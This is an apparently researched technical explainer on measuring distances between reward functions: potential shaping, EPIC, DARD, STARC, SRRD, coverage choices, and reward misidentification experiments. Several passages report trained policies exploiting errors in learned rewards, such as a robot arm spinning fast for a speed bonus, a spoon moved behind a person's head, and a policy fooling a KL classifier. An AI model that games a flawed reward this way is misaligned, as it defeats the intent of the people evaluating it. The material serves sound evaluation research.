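Standardising scores removes the effects of adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive factor, neither of which changes which policy is best. In tasks where one state leads to another, potential shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged, but standardising does not remove it. Shaping can alter nearly every number in a reward function, so a comparison of reward models for a robot or a tool-using agent may show a huge difference between two models that lead to identical behaviour.

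### Scaling, shifting and shaping

Multiplying every reward by 5 multiplies every policy's return by 5, so the policies stay in the same order. Adding a constant $c$ to every step of an endless run adds $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = c/(1-\gamma)$ to every policy's return, which also preserves the order. But if the policy can influence when a run ends, adding a constant can change the order. A robot that loses 1 point per step until it finishes a job will hurry, but if 2 points are added to every step, it earns 1 point for each step it delays finishing.

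Potential shaping gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. The reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ then becomes

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the added terms contribute

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

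Each potential between the first and last states appears twice with the same weight, once with a plus sign when the run enters the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the analogy with physics that gave potentials their name, in which the energy needed to climb a hill against gravity depends on the heights of the two end points and not on the path. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so it cannot change $\Phi(s_0)$. The other remaining term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, shrinks to zero as the run gets longer if the potentials are bounded. In runs that end, this term stays, and shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if every possible end state has a potential of zero.

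*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential shaping as a safe way to give a learning system hints, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal. It also proved that any other added term can lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment. Jenner and colleagues show that even when some transitions are known to be impossible, potential shaping remains the only safe addition as long as the agent might be able to choose among the remaining transitions. More changes become harmless when the transitions are fully known, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all those that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

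### What raw measures make of shaping

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is either on the floor or on its dock and can choose at every step where to be next. It earns 1 for each step that ends on the dock. Shaping this reward with a potential of 10 for the dock and 0 for the floor, at $\gamma = 0.9$, adds 9 to the step from floor to dock, subtracts 10 from the step from dock to floor, and subtracts 1 from staying on the dock. By contrast, the reward in the last row of the table has a different best policy because it penalizes the robot for docking.

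| Reward | Floor to floor | Floor to dock | Dock to floor | Dock to dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Under both the original and shaped rewards, the best policy is to go to the dock and stay there, even though the shaped reward for staying is zero. On the run floor, dock, dock, floor, the original return is $1 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.9$ and the shaped return is also $10 + 0 - 8.1 = 1.9$.

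The penalty for leaving is needed to keep the best policy unchanged. Suppose an engineer adds only the bonus of 9 for reaching the dock. Starting on the floor, a robot that docks and stays then has a return of 19, while one that shuttles back and forth collects 10 every second step, for a return of 52.6. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to bonuses of this kind, which are not differences of potentials.

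The next table shows how far the shaped and reversed rewards are from the original. KL compares softmax distributions over the four transitions at temperature 1, with the original as the first argument.

| Measure | Shaped (same best policy) | Reversed (opposite best policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 45.5 | 2 |
| Softmax KL, raw rewards | 6.41 nats | 0.46 nats |
| Softmax KL, standardised rewards | 0.25 nats | 1.52 nats |

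Squared error and raw KL both put the harmless change much further away than the complete reversal. Standardising corrects the order but leaves the harmless change at 0.25 nats, not far below the 0.32 nats produced by swapping the top two states in the earlier four-state example. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) reject both KL and Euclidean distance for comparing reward functions on these grounds.

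Squared error can also be very small between reward functions that rank all policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that shrinking a reward function and its exact opposite towards zero makes the distance between them as small as you like, without changing how either one ranks policies.

### EPIC: cancel the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues' solution is EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first canonicalises each reward function, meaning that it rewrites the function so that all shaped versions of it come out the same:

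$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Inside the average, $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws from one fixed distribution over states, and $A$ is a draw from a distribution over actions.

The term $-\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving $s$, and therefore their average, by $\Phi(s)$, so subtracting the average adds $\Phi(s)$ back. Similarly, the term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S')]$ cancels the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ that shaping added for the state just entered. But both averages also introduce the potentials of the random destinations $S'$. The last term, $-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')]$, cancels these potentials and any constant shift in the reward. Because this term is the same for every transition and adding a constant doesn't change a correlation, Gleave and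 colleagues leave it out when they estimate EPIC from samples.

For the vacuum cleaner, with both states equally likely, the average shaped reward is 5 for leaving the floor, −5 for leaving the dock, and 0 overall. The canonical reward for going from floor to dock is therefore

$$10 + 0.9 \times (-5) - 5 - 0 = 0.5.$$

The original reward averages 0.5 in all three places, which gives $1 + 0.45 - 0.5 - 0.45 = 0.5$ for the same step. The two functions also agree on the other transitions. Both become −0.5 for steps that end on the floor and 0.5 for steps that end on the dock.

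EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution of transitions and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Correlation ignores positive scaling, so this step removes the last of the differences that cannot change the best policy. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The shaped vacuum reward is at distance 0 from the original, and the reversed one is at distance 1.

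Unlike KL divergence, EPIC distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. This is useful when the true reward is hard to query, for instance because people supply it. A team can build a stand-in once that is easier to query, then compare every learned reward with it. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward at a distance of 0.10 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true reward.

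#### Results on hand-written rewards

Gleave and colleagues first tried EPIC on a three-by-three grid, where they could compute it exactly. The distance between a reward called Sparse and a scaled, shaped version of it called Dense was 0, although the two look nothing alike. The distance was 0.27 between Path and Cliff, the two rewards from the first section that share a best route only as long as the agent never slips.

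EPIC was also compared with two simpler methods. The first correlates the total returns of whole episodes. In a task where an agent accelerates along a line towards the origin, it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. This happened because shaping changes each return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, as derived above, and the starting position was random, so the change varied from episode to episode. The second method searches for the shaped and rescaled version of one reward that lies closest to the other. It gave 0.58 for an equivalent pair because the search didn't find the best match. EPIC gave less than 0.001 for both equivalent pairs in that task. Return correlation did have one advantage in a task with a simulated hopping robot, where it put rewards for running and for backflipping closer together when they favoured the same direction. EPIC gave about 0.71 for every pairing of a running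 reward with a backflipping reward.

#### Results on learned rewards

Gleave and colleagues trained four reward models for PointMaze, a task in which an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. One model used regression on true reward values, and one used preferences between short stretches of behaviour. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations while training a policy to imitate them. One of these scored only states, and the other scored states and actions. They then trained new policies on each reward model and measured the policies' true return, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives each model's EPIC distance from the true reward, measured on transitions from random actions, from an expert and from a mixture of the two, along with the policies' returns averaged over nine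 runs.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

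EPIC clearly separates the two usable reward models, the regression model and the preference model, from the two bad ones, whichever transitions are used to compute it. In the original maze, the 95% intervals for the returns of policies trained on the regression model, the preference model and the true reward all overlap. In the altered maze, policies trained on the preference model earned higher returns than those trained on the regression model (−4.9 to −5.2 against −5.6 to −6.8), although the preference model's EPIC distance from the true reward was about twice as large. The experiment had only four learned models, in two well-separated groups, so it supports using EPIC to reject poor reward models more than to rank good ones.

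The policies trained alongside the two adversarial reward models did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Only policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed. The rewards were apparently sensible on the transitions that the original policies made but misleading elsewhere, so both reward models would have passed a test that used only those policies.

### DARD: score only what can happen

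EPIC's averages run over pairs of states drawn independently, so they include steps that the environment does not allow, such as a household robot jumping from one end of a room to the other. A formula can score such a jump as well as any other step. A trained network has never seen one and may return almost any number. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, which uses a model of the environment to choose the destinations:

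$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $S'$ is the state reached by taking a random action from $s$, and $S''$ is the state reached by taking one from $s'$. The potentials cancel as before, and the final step is again to compute the Pearson distance. The last term is still slightly unrealistic because it scores a move from $S'$ to $S''$, even though $S''$ was drawn as a successor of $s'$, but $S'$ and $S''$ are usually close together.

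The paper tests DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. The next table shows distances from the true reward over transitions from random actions, averaged over five runs. "Noise on impossible steps" is a hand-written reward that equals the shaped true reward on every possible transition and gives random numbers on the rest. Policies trained on the true reward had returns of 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher.

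| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped true reward | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, trained on impossible steps too | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
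| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC gave the ordinary regression model a distance of 0.690 from the true reward, close to that of two unrelated rewards, although policies trained on that model performed as well as any. Including impossible transitions in the model's training data reduced the distance to 0.014, which shows that those transitions caused the high distance. In Reacher, EPIC rated the preference model closer to the true reward than the regression model, even though policies trained on the preference model achieved less than half the return of those trained on the regression model.

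DARD ranked those two models correctly, but the small rise in distance, from 0.050 to 0.064, is a poor indication of how far the return falls, from 82 to 33. DARD distances also depend on the coverage distribution. With an expert's transitions, the good regression model had a distance of 0.184, far higher than the bad preference model's distance with random transitions, so only distances computed with the same coverage distribution are comparable.

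Replacing the simulator with a learned model of the environment hardly changed the results, except in Reacher with expert transitions, where the regression model's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The rewards there were sensitive to small errors in the predicted states, and these errors made the reward functions look more alike than they were. DARD is also a poor choice when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as they do when time steps are short and the reward is something like distance to the goal. Subtracting the local average then removes most of the signal and leaves the reward model's noise.

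### STARC: keep only what affects the ranking of policies

In the workshop paper *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022) called the designs of EPIC and DARD ad hoc and argued that both methods remove only some of the harmless changes and fail badly in some settings. They defined a general class of distances that includes EPIC as a special case. All three also worked on STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison, 2023), a family of distances computed by canonicalising the rewards, normalising them, and measuring the distance between the results.

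STARC's canonical form also removes differences in how a reward is spread over the possible outcomes of an action. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's wheels slip, so that driving to the dock succeeds half the time. One reward gives 2 for arriving and 0 for slipping, and another gives 1 either way. The robot can choose whether to try but not whether it slips, and a try is worth 1 on average under both rewards, so the same policies are best under both. A method that removes only shaping can still count the two rewards as different. Skalse and colleagues call this change in how the reward is spread S′-redistribution. They use a theorem that two rewards rank all policies in a given environment identically if and only if they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution.

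The equivalence depends on the environment. If repairing the wheels raises the success rate to 90%, a try is worth 1.8 under the first reward and still 1 under the second. A STARC distance therefore applies to one set of transition probabilities, while EPIC is designed to cover any. Skalse and colleagues suggest computing the distance with the transitions of the environment where the policy will run.

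For the first step they recommend a formula that they call Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. Pick any fixed policy $\pi$, for example one that acts at random, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be its expected return from state $s$ under the reward in question. Then

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where the average is over the states $S'$ that action $a$ can lead to. Averaging over outcomes removes any redistribution. Shaping lowers $V^\pi(s)$ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, so the two value terms cancel it. The result has a familiar meaning in reinforcement learning: it is the advantage of $a$, the amount by which taking $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards beats following $\pi$ from the start. For a vacuum cleaner that moves at random (without slipping), the values of floor and dock are 5 and 5 under the original reward and 5 and −5 under the shaped one. VAL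 turns both into the same −0.5 and 0.5 as EPIC did.

The second step divides the canonical reward by its size, which can be measured as the square root of its summed squares or the gap between the best and worst possible returns, for example. A reward that is zero everywhere stays as it is. The third step measures the distance between the two scaled rewards, for instance with Euclidean distance. This distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. That is a stricter test than having the same best policy, and it matters because training rarely reaches the best policy. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret.

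An alternative first step is to replace a reward with the equivalent version that has the smallest sum of squares. In a summary also called *STARC*, Skalse (2025) recommends that version for proofs and VAL for experiments, since one can estimate VAL wherever reinforcement learning is possible.

Estimates of this kind can be well off in absolute terms. Skalse and colleagues compared hand-written rewards in Reacher using VAL and Euclidean distance. With this combination, unrelated rewards should be about 1.41 apart and opposites 2. The estimated distance from the true reward to a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0. The distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite. The order is right, but a reader who saw only the 0.90 would think two equivalent rewards were quite different. The researchers suspect that sampling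 noise adds up because the calculation sums absolute values. Measuring the distance between two copies of the same reward with different random shaping would show how large this error is in a given task.

### When only a few transitions are on record

All the methods so far assume that the reward function can be evaluated on any transition. Sometimes only a log of transitions and their rewards is available. A ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 transitions. EPIC's sample formula divides by the number of transitions it requires, not the number in the log, so missing transitions distort its averages.

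Nyanhongo and colleagues show the effect in an environment with eight states and one action. In each of 1,000 simulations, they gave every transition a reward of 1, added random shaping, and computed EPIC's canonical reward for one transition. When no transitions were missing, the shaping cancelled and the canonical reward was always about 0. Its standard deviation rose to 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and to 7.36 when 77% were missing.

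Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), takes its averages over successors that occur in the data. Write $m(X \to Y)$ for the average reward of steps from the states in $X$ to the states in $Y$. The canonical reward is then

$$\begin{aligned} C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') &+ \gamma\, m(s' \to S_1) - m(s \to S_2) - \gamma\, m(S_3 \to S_4) \\ &+ \gamma^2 \big[m(S_1 \to S_5) - m(S_4 \to S_5)\big] + \gamma \big[m(S_3 \to S_6) - m(S_2 \to S_6)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

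$S_1$ and $S_2$ contain the successors of $s'$ and $s$, respectively. $S_3$ contains all starting states in the sample, and $S_4$ contains their successors. $S_5$ and $S_6$ contain the successors of states in $S_1$ and $S_2$, respectively. The first line resembles EPIC's formula, but its four groups of states may have different average potentials, which no longer cancel. The second line removes these remaining potentials. However, it averages over transitions from $S_4$ to $S_5$ and from $S_3$ to $S_6$, and some of these can be missing from the sample because states in the second group may not follow those in the first.

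Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove a bound on the shaping that remains, relative to the largest value the canonical reward could take. SRRD's bound is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. But that largest value rises with the number of terms in the formula, and SRRD's formula has eight terms while DARD's and EPIC's have four. So the theorem does not show that SRRD leaves less shaping than DARD in absolute terms.

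The experiments are better evidence. On 20-by-20 versions of a grid task and of Bouncing Balls, the researchers sampled transitions from a reward and from a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was 0. Over 200 trials per setting, SRRD needed much less coverage than DARD or EPIC to approach 0. When the agent could only move to neighbouring cells, which kept coverage under 10%, EPIC barely outperformed a plain correlation with no canonicalisation.

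The researchers then used each distance to guess which agent a reward function came from, by looking at the most similar labelled examples. They ran 28 tests, covering four sources of rewards in each of seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 tests and than DARD in 24. Its lead was largest on hand-written rewards, to which the researchers had often added shaping themselves. On the grid, for example, its accuracy was 75.8%, against 69.3% for EPIC. On rewards inferred from behaviour, its lead was often one or two percentage points. How much SRRD helps in practice therefore depends on how much of the difference between real reward models is due to shaping, which these tests do not show.

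### Choosing a method

| What is available | Method |
|---|---|
| Rewards that are reliable on any transition; environment unknown or likely to change | EPIC |
| A learned reward model and one-step predictions of a stable environment | DARD |
| A simulator of the environment where the policy will run | STARC with VAL |
| Only a log of transitions and rewards | SRRD |

STARC seems preferable to DARD where both can be computed. It removes more harmless differences, and VAL never uses the reward of an impossible step. Skalse and colleagues show that DARD's last term can include rewards for impossible steps. In their example, three states follow one another in a loop whatever the agent does, so all policies are equally good, yet DARD can report a positive distance between two rewards that differ only on steps that never happen. However, STARC requires an estimate of $V^\pi$ for every reward function,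 while DARD needs only one-step predictions. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating $V^\pi$ can take as much computation as the policy training that direct comparison is meant to avoid.

EPIC can also take a lot of compute. In their standard setting, Gleave and colleagues used two samples of 32,768 and needed about a billion reward evaluations, which is feasible for a small network but not for a reward model with billions of parameters.

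Reward models that give one score to a whole response need hardly any of this. The prompt $x$ is the starting state, the response ends the run, and the end state has a potential of zero, so all that remains of shaping is the term $-\Phi(x)$. This is the arbitrary constant for each prompt that preference training leaves undetermined. VAL likewise reduces to

$$r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y')\big],$$

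the score minus the average score of responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the per-prompt mean over a shared set of responses therefore does the whole job of canonicalisation, and EPIC's averages over random next states have no counterpart.

Skalse and colleagues note that, for a single choice, two sets of scores represent the same preferences over all gambles if and only if they differ by a constant and a positive factor. Over many prompts, each prompt can have its own constant, but all prompts must share the same factor. Doubling the scores on medical prompts alone doesn't change any prompt's best response, but it can change which of two imperfect policies has the higher average score. This is another reason to divide by one standard deviation for the whole list rather than one per prompt. Shaping matters again when a reward model scores every turn of a conversation or every action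 of an agent, because those scores add up over a run.

For tasks with several steps, KL divergence makes little sense unless the rewards are canonicalised first. One way to compute it is to take the softmax of the rewards over the actions available in each state, as one does over the responses to each prompt. In the vacuum example, the KL between the original and the shaped reward is 2.11 nats in both states with raw rewards, and 0 with canonical rewards. The raw rewards give a nonzero KL because the softmax cancels $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action, but not $\gamma\Phi(s')$, which depends on where the action leads.

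A KL computed from VAL's canonical rewards is easy to interpret. The softmax of the advantages describes a policy that starts from $\pi$ and shifts towards actions with higher advantages under the reward model, so the KL measures how differently two reward models would change the same starting policy at a stated temperature. The advantages still need a common scale, with one divisor for all states. EPIC, DARD, SRRD and STARC use a correlation or a norm instead, and the published regret guarantees apply to those distances, not to a KL computed from the same canonical rewards.

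## Choosing the states on which the models are compared

Every distance and KL divergence described so far is calculated over some collection of states, transitions or responses. The person running the comparison chooses this collection, called the coverage distribution, and that choice can affect the result more than the formula does.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner should get a reward of 1 on its dock and 0 anywhere else. A learned reward model is correct everywhere except at one spot behind the sofa, where it gives 2. A policy trained on this model will go behind the sofa and stay there. The table compares the model with the true reward on six samples of states, using the Pearson distance (the last step of EPIC) and softmax KL at temperature 1 with the true reward as the first argument.

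| Share of sample on the dock | Share behind the sofa | Pearson distance | Softmax KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.03 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 0% | 100% | undefined | 0 |

Only the states change from row to row. The two reward functions, and the behaviour each leads to, stay the same. A tester who never looks behind the sofa finds no difference between the rewards. One who looks only at the dock and the sofa gets the largest possible distance, because the two rewards rank those places in opposite orders. The last row uses only states sampled from the trained robot. The learned score is too high by the same amount in all of them, and neither measure can detect a constant difference.

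### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues built a test case of this kind for EPIC. Their Mirage reward is for PointMaze, the walled maze they also used to test learned rewards. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal. This state is far from the agent, on the other side of the wall. Policies trained on Mirage failed, with average returns of −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 in the altered one, compared with −5.2 and −6.6 for policies trained on the true reward.

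On transitions from random actions, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017, about half that of the regression model, whose policies did well. On an expert's transitions it was 0.00005, the same figure that the method gave for the true reward compared with itself. On a mixture of the two it was 0.397. (The paper multiplies these distances by 1,000 and prints 17.0, 0.05 and 397.)

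Random actions seldom take the agent as far as the mirage, and an expert has no reason to go there. In the mixture, the agent had a 5% chance at each step of switching between the two, so it followed each for about 20 steps at a time. Expert actions took it around the wall, and random actions took it off the path to the goal. The estimate under random actions alone was also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.035, presumably because it depended on a few chance visits.

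Using a different distance would not have solved the problem. Correlating the total returns of whole episodes gave a distance below 0.00001 on the expert's behaviour. Gleave and colleagues note that any method that treats the reward model as a black box, including training a policy and watching how it behaves, gives information only about the transitions that occur in the test.

Poor coverage can also make a good reward model look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined a randomly acting agent to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression model's distance from the true reward rose from 0.036 to 0.705. One of the adversarial models had a distance of 0.558, so it looked better than the regression model even though its policies had failed.

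### What each choice can miss

| Source of states | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's training data | What the model had a chance to learn | Anything new that a policy does |
| Random behaviour | Ordinary states and common mistakes | States that take many correct steps to reach |
| Expert behaviour | States on the way to success | Mistakes, recoveries and harmful shortcuts |
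| A mixture of random and expert | Mistakes made in places that only an expert reaches | Strategies unlike either |
| The policies trained on each reward model | States where an error affects these policies | States that matter to other policies or environments |

Expert behaviour covers the narrowest range of states of these options. In the Reacher task, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* found that an expert's states cluster near the target. The reward near the target depends mainly on whether the arm is inside the success zone, so small prediction errors distorted the DARD distances. One remedy is to take expert transitions from a randomised version of the best policy, as *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) did to get slightly more coverage.

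Theoretical results support comparing the models on the states that the trained policies visit. EPIC has a proven limit on how much return a policy can lose, and Nyanhongo and colleagues prove a similar limit for SRRD. Both limits apply only if the coverage distribution includes every transition that the best policy for either reward makes, and they loosen as those transitions become rarer in the sample. If a policy spends a tenth of its time on a transition that makes up a millionth of the sample, the limit is at least 100,000 times looser than under perfect coverage.

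But someone has to train those policies first, which direct comparison is meant to avoid. The policies also depend on the training algorithm, its random seed and how long it runs. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. They advise against including impossible transitions, which use up part of the sample and loosen the limit.

### Accurate in testing, wrong in use

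A broad mixture may still miss the states that matter. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward models that passed their tests but then produced bad policies. Their main tasks were Reacher and two simulated care tasks, in which a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm.

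To generate training data, they replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of the resulting trajectories, and trained reward models on these labels. The test set had 1,770 pairs from separate trajectories of the same kind. They then trained one set of policies on the learned rewards and another on the true reward, with three seeds each.

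| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Task success, learned reward | Task success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies trained on the learned reward model had optimised it successfully. In Reacher, the model gave them an average score of 45.0, compared with only 3.4 for the policies trained on the true reward. Under the true reward, the policies trained on the learned model did worse, averaging −42.7 compared with −5.6 for the others.

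The policy trained on the learned reward folded the robot's arm and spun it very fast. High speed went with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the reward model had learned a small bonus for speed. The bonus hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, and the model correctly ranked an arm that merely folded below one that reached the target. But the bonus outweighed everything else at the speeds the policy reached. In the Feeding task, most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to score the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of its absolute value, so it gave even higher scores for moving the spoon behind the person's head.

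More data of the same kind helped little. Increasing the dataset from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised test accuracy in Reacher from 93.9% to 96.6% and task success from 4% to 10%. Removing input features that had no effect on the true reward, such as the arm's speed, helped far more. The larger datasets did produce roughly correct reward models for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Tien and colleagues attribute this to its simple reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

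### When a better-looking model is worse

Test accuracy is also a comparison on a particular coverage distribution, that of the test pairs. To see how much the distribution mattered, Tien and colleagues measured each reward model's EPIC distance from the true reward twice, first on states from the reward model's training data and then on states from policy training.

| Reward model | Distance on reward-learning states | Distance on the policy's states |
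|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Clean labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network's reward looked closer to the true reward on the reward-learning states and further from it on the policy's states. Converting the distances back to correlations with the true reward gives 0.91 for the larger network and 0.89 for the smaller one on the reward-learning states. On the policy's states, the larger network's correlation fell to zero and the smaller network's to 0.28.

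The noisy labels came from a simulated annotator that chose between trajectories according to the Bradley–Terry model, so it sometimes picked the worse one. Where Tien and colleagues counted these errors, they found them in just under 3% of pairs. The ranking also reversed with these labels, but all four distances correspond to correlations between 0.95 and 0.97, so this reversal is weaker evidence. On the reward-learning states, the two learned models were 0.220 apart, further from each other than either was from the true reward.

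The last two rows are an exception. They come from a separate Feeding experiment in which one reward model had no information about the food itself. Its policy moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4.0% of the time, against 97.3% for the policy of the model with full information. The model without food information did badly on both sets of states. A reward model that lacks necessary information makes errors even on its training data, so an ordinary test can expose it, whereas one that relies on a misleading cue may make no errors until a policy breaks the link between the cue and the true reward.

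The states used for reward learning in these experiments came from a mixture of expert and random behaviour, much like the one that exposed Mirage. Gleave and colleagues knew where the mirage was, so they could tell that the mixture reached it. In Reacher, neither an expert nor a randomly moving arm spins at full speed, so a mixture of the two is unlikely to include that state.

### Estimating how far the policy has moved

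Tien and colleagues also estimated a KL divergence between the state-action pairs in the reward model's training data and those that the trained policy visited. Neither distribution has a formula, so they trained a neural network to classify which source a pair came from, using the individual state-action pairs from 50 trajectories per source.

The method works because a perfect classifier's output contains the ratio of the two distributions. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a pair $x$ in the training data and $q(x)$ its probability under the policy. If the classifier sees equal numbers from each source, the best probability it can give for "training data" is

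$$D(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \ln\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)} = \ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The average of this log ratio over the training data is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, and the negative of its average over the policy's pairs is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Tien and colleagues report the sum of the two.

This calculation doesn't use reward scores, so it measures distribution shift rather than disagreement between reward functions. A perfect reward model trained only on clumsy behaviour should produce a skilled policy, and therefore a large KL. A wrong reward model can have a small KL if its policy does the wrong thing in familiar states.

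Even so, anything that made reward learning harder was expected to push the policy further from the training data. Every change in the next table makes reward learning harder.

| Task | Change | KL before | KL after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Hide the food from the reward model | 4.7 | 45.7 |
| Feeding, with irrelevant features | Add label noise | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Feeding, without irrelevant features | Add label noise | 7.0 | 8.0 |
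| Reacher, 7,140 pairs | Add label noise | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| Itch scratching | Add irrelevant features | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| Itch scratching | Remove the "scratched" indicator | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Feeding | Add irrelevant features | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Reacher, 52,326 pairs | Add label noise | 7.4 | 6.7 |

Six of the eight results fit the pattern, but in the other two the KL fell. Tien and colleagues explain that irrelevant features made little difference to performance in Feeding because the misleading cue there, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, is relevant to the task. They offer no such explanation for Reacher, although they found that label noise generally led to much worse policies. Enlarging the reward network also had mixed effects. In one set of runs, it raised the KL from 25.4 to 32.8 in Feeding but lowered it from 64.2 to 57.7 in Reacher.

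The estimates have no error bars, and the large ones are imprecise. If both directions contribute equally to a KL of 45.7, the classifier's typical odds are more than 8 billion to one, which is too high to verify with 50 trajectories from each source. A value that large is best read as "almost no overlap". A KL of 4.7 corresponds to odds of about 11 to one, which a sample of this size can plausibly support.

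Tien and colleagues then tried two remedies. First, they subtracted the estimated KL, with weights from 0.01 to 10, from the learned reward to keep the policy near familiar states. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy found states that also fooled the classifier. Second, over 50 rounds, they collected new trajectories from the latest policy, labelled them and retrained the reward model. The policies still performed poorly, even though test error stayed very low.

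### State-visitation divergence and reward hacking

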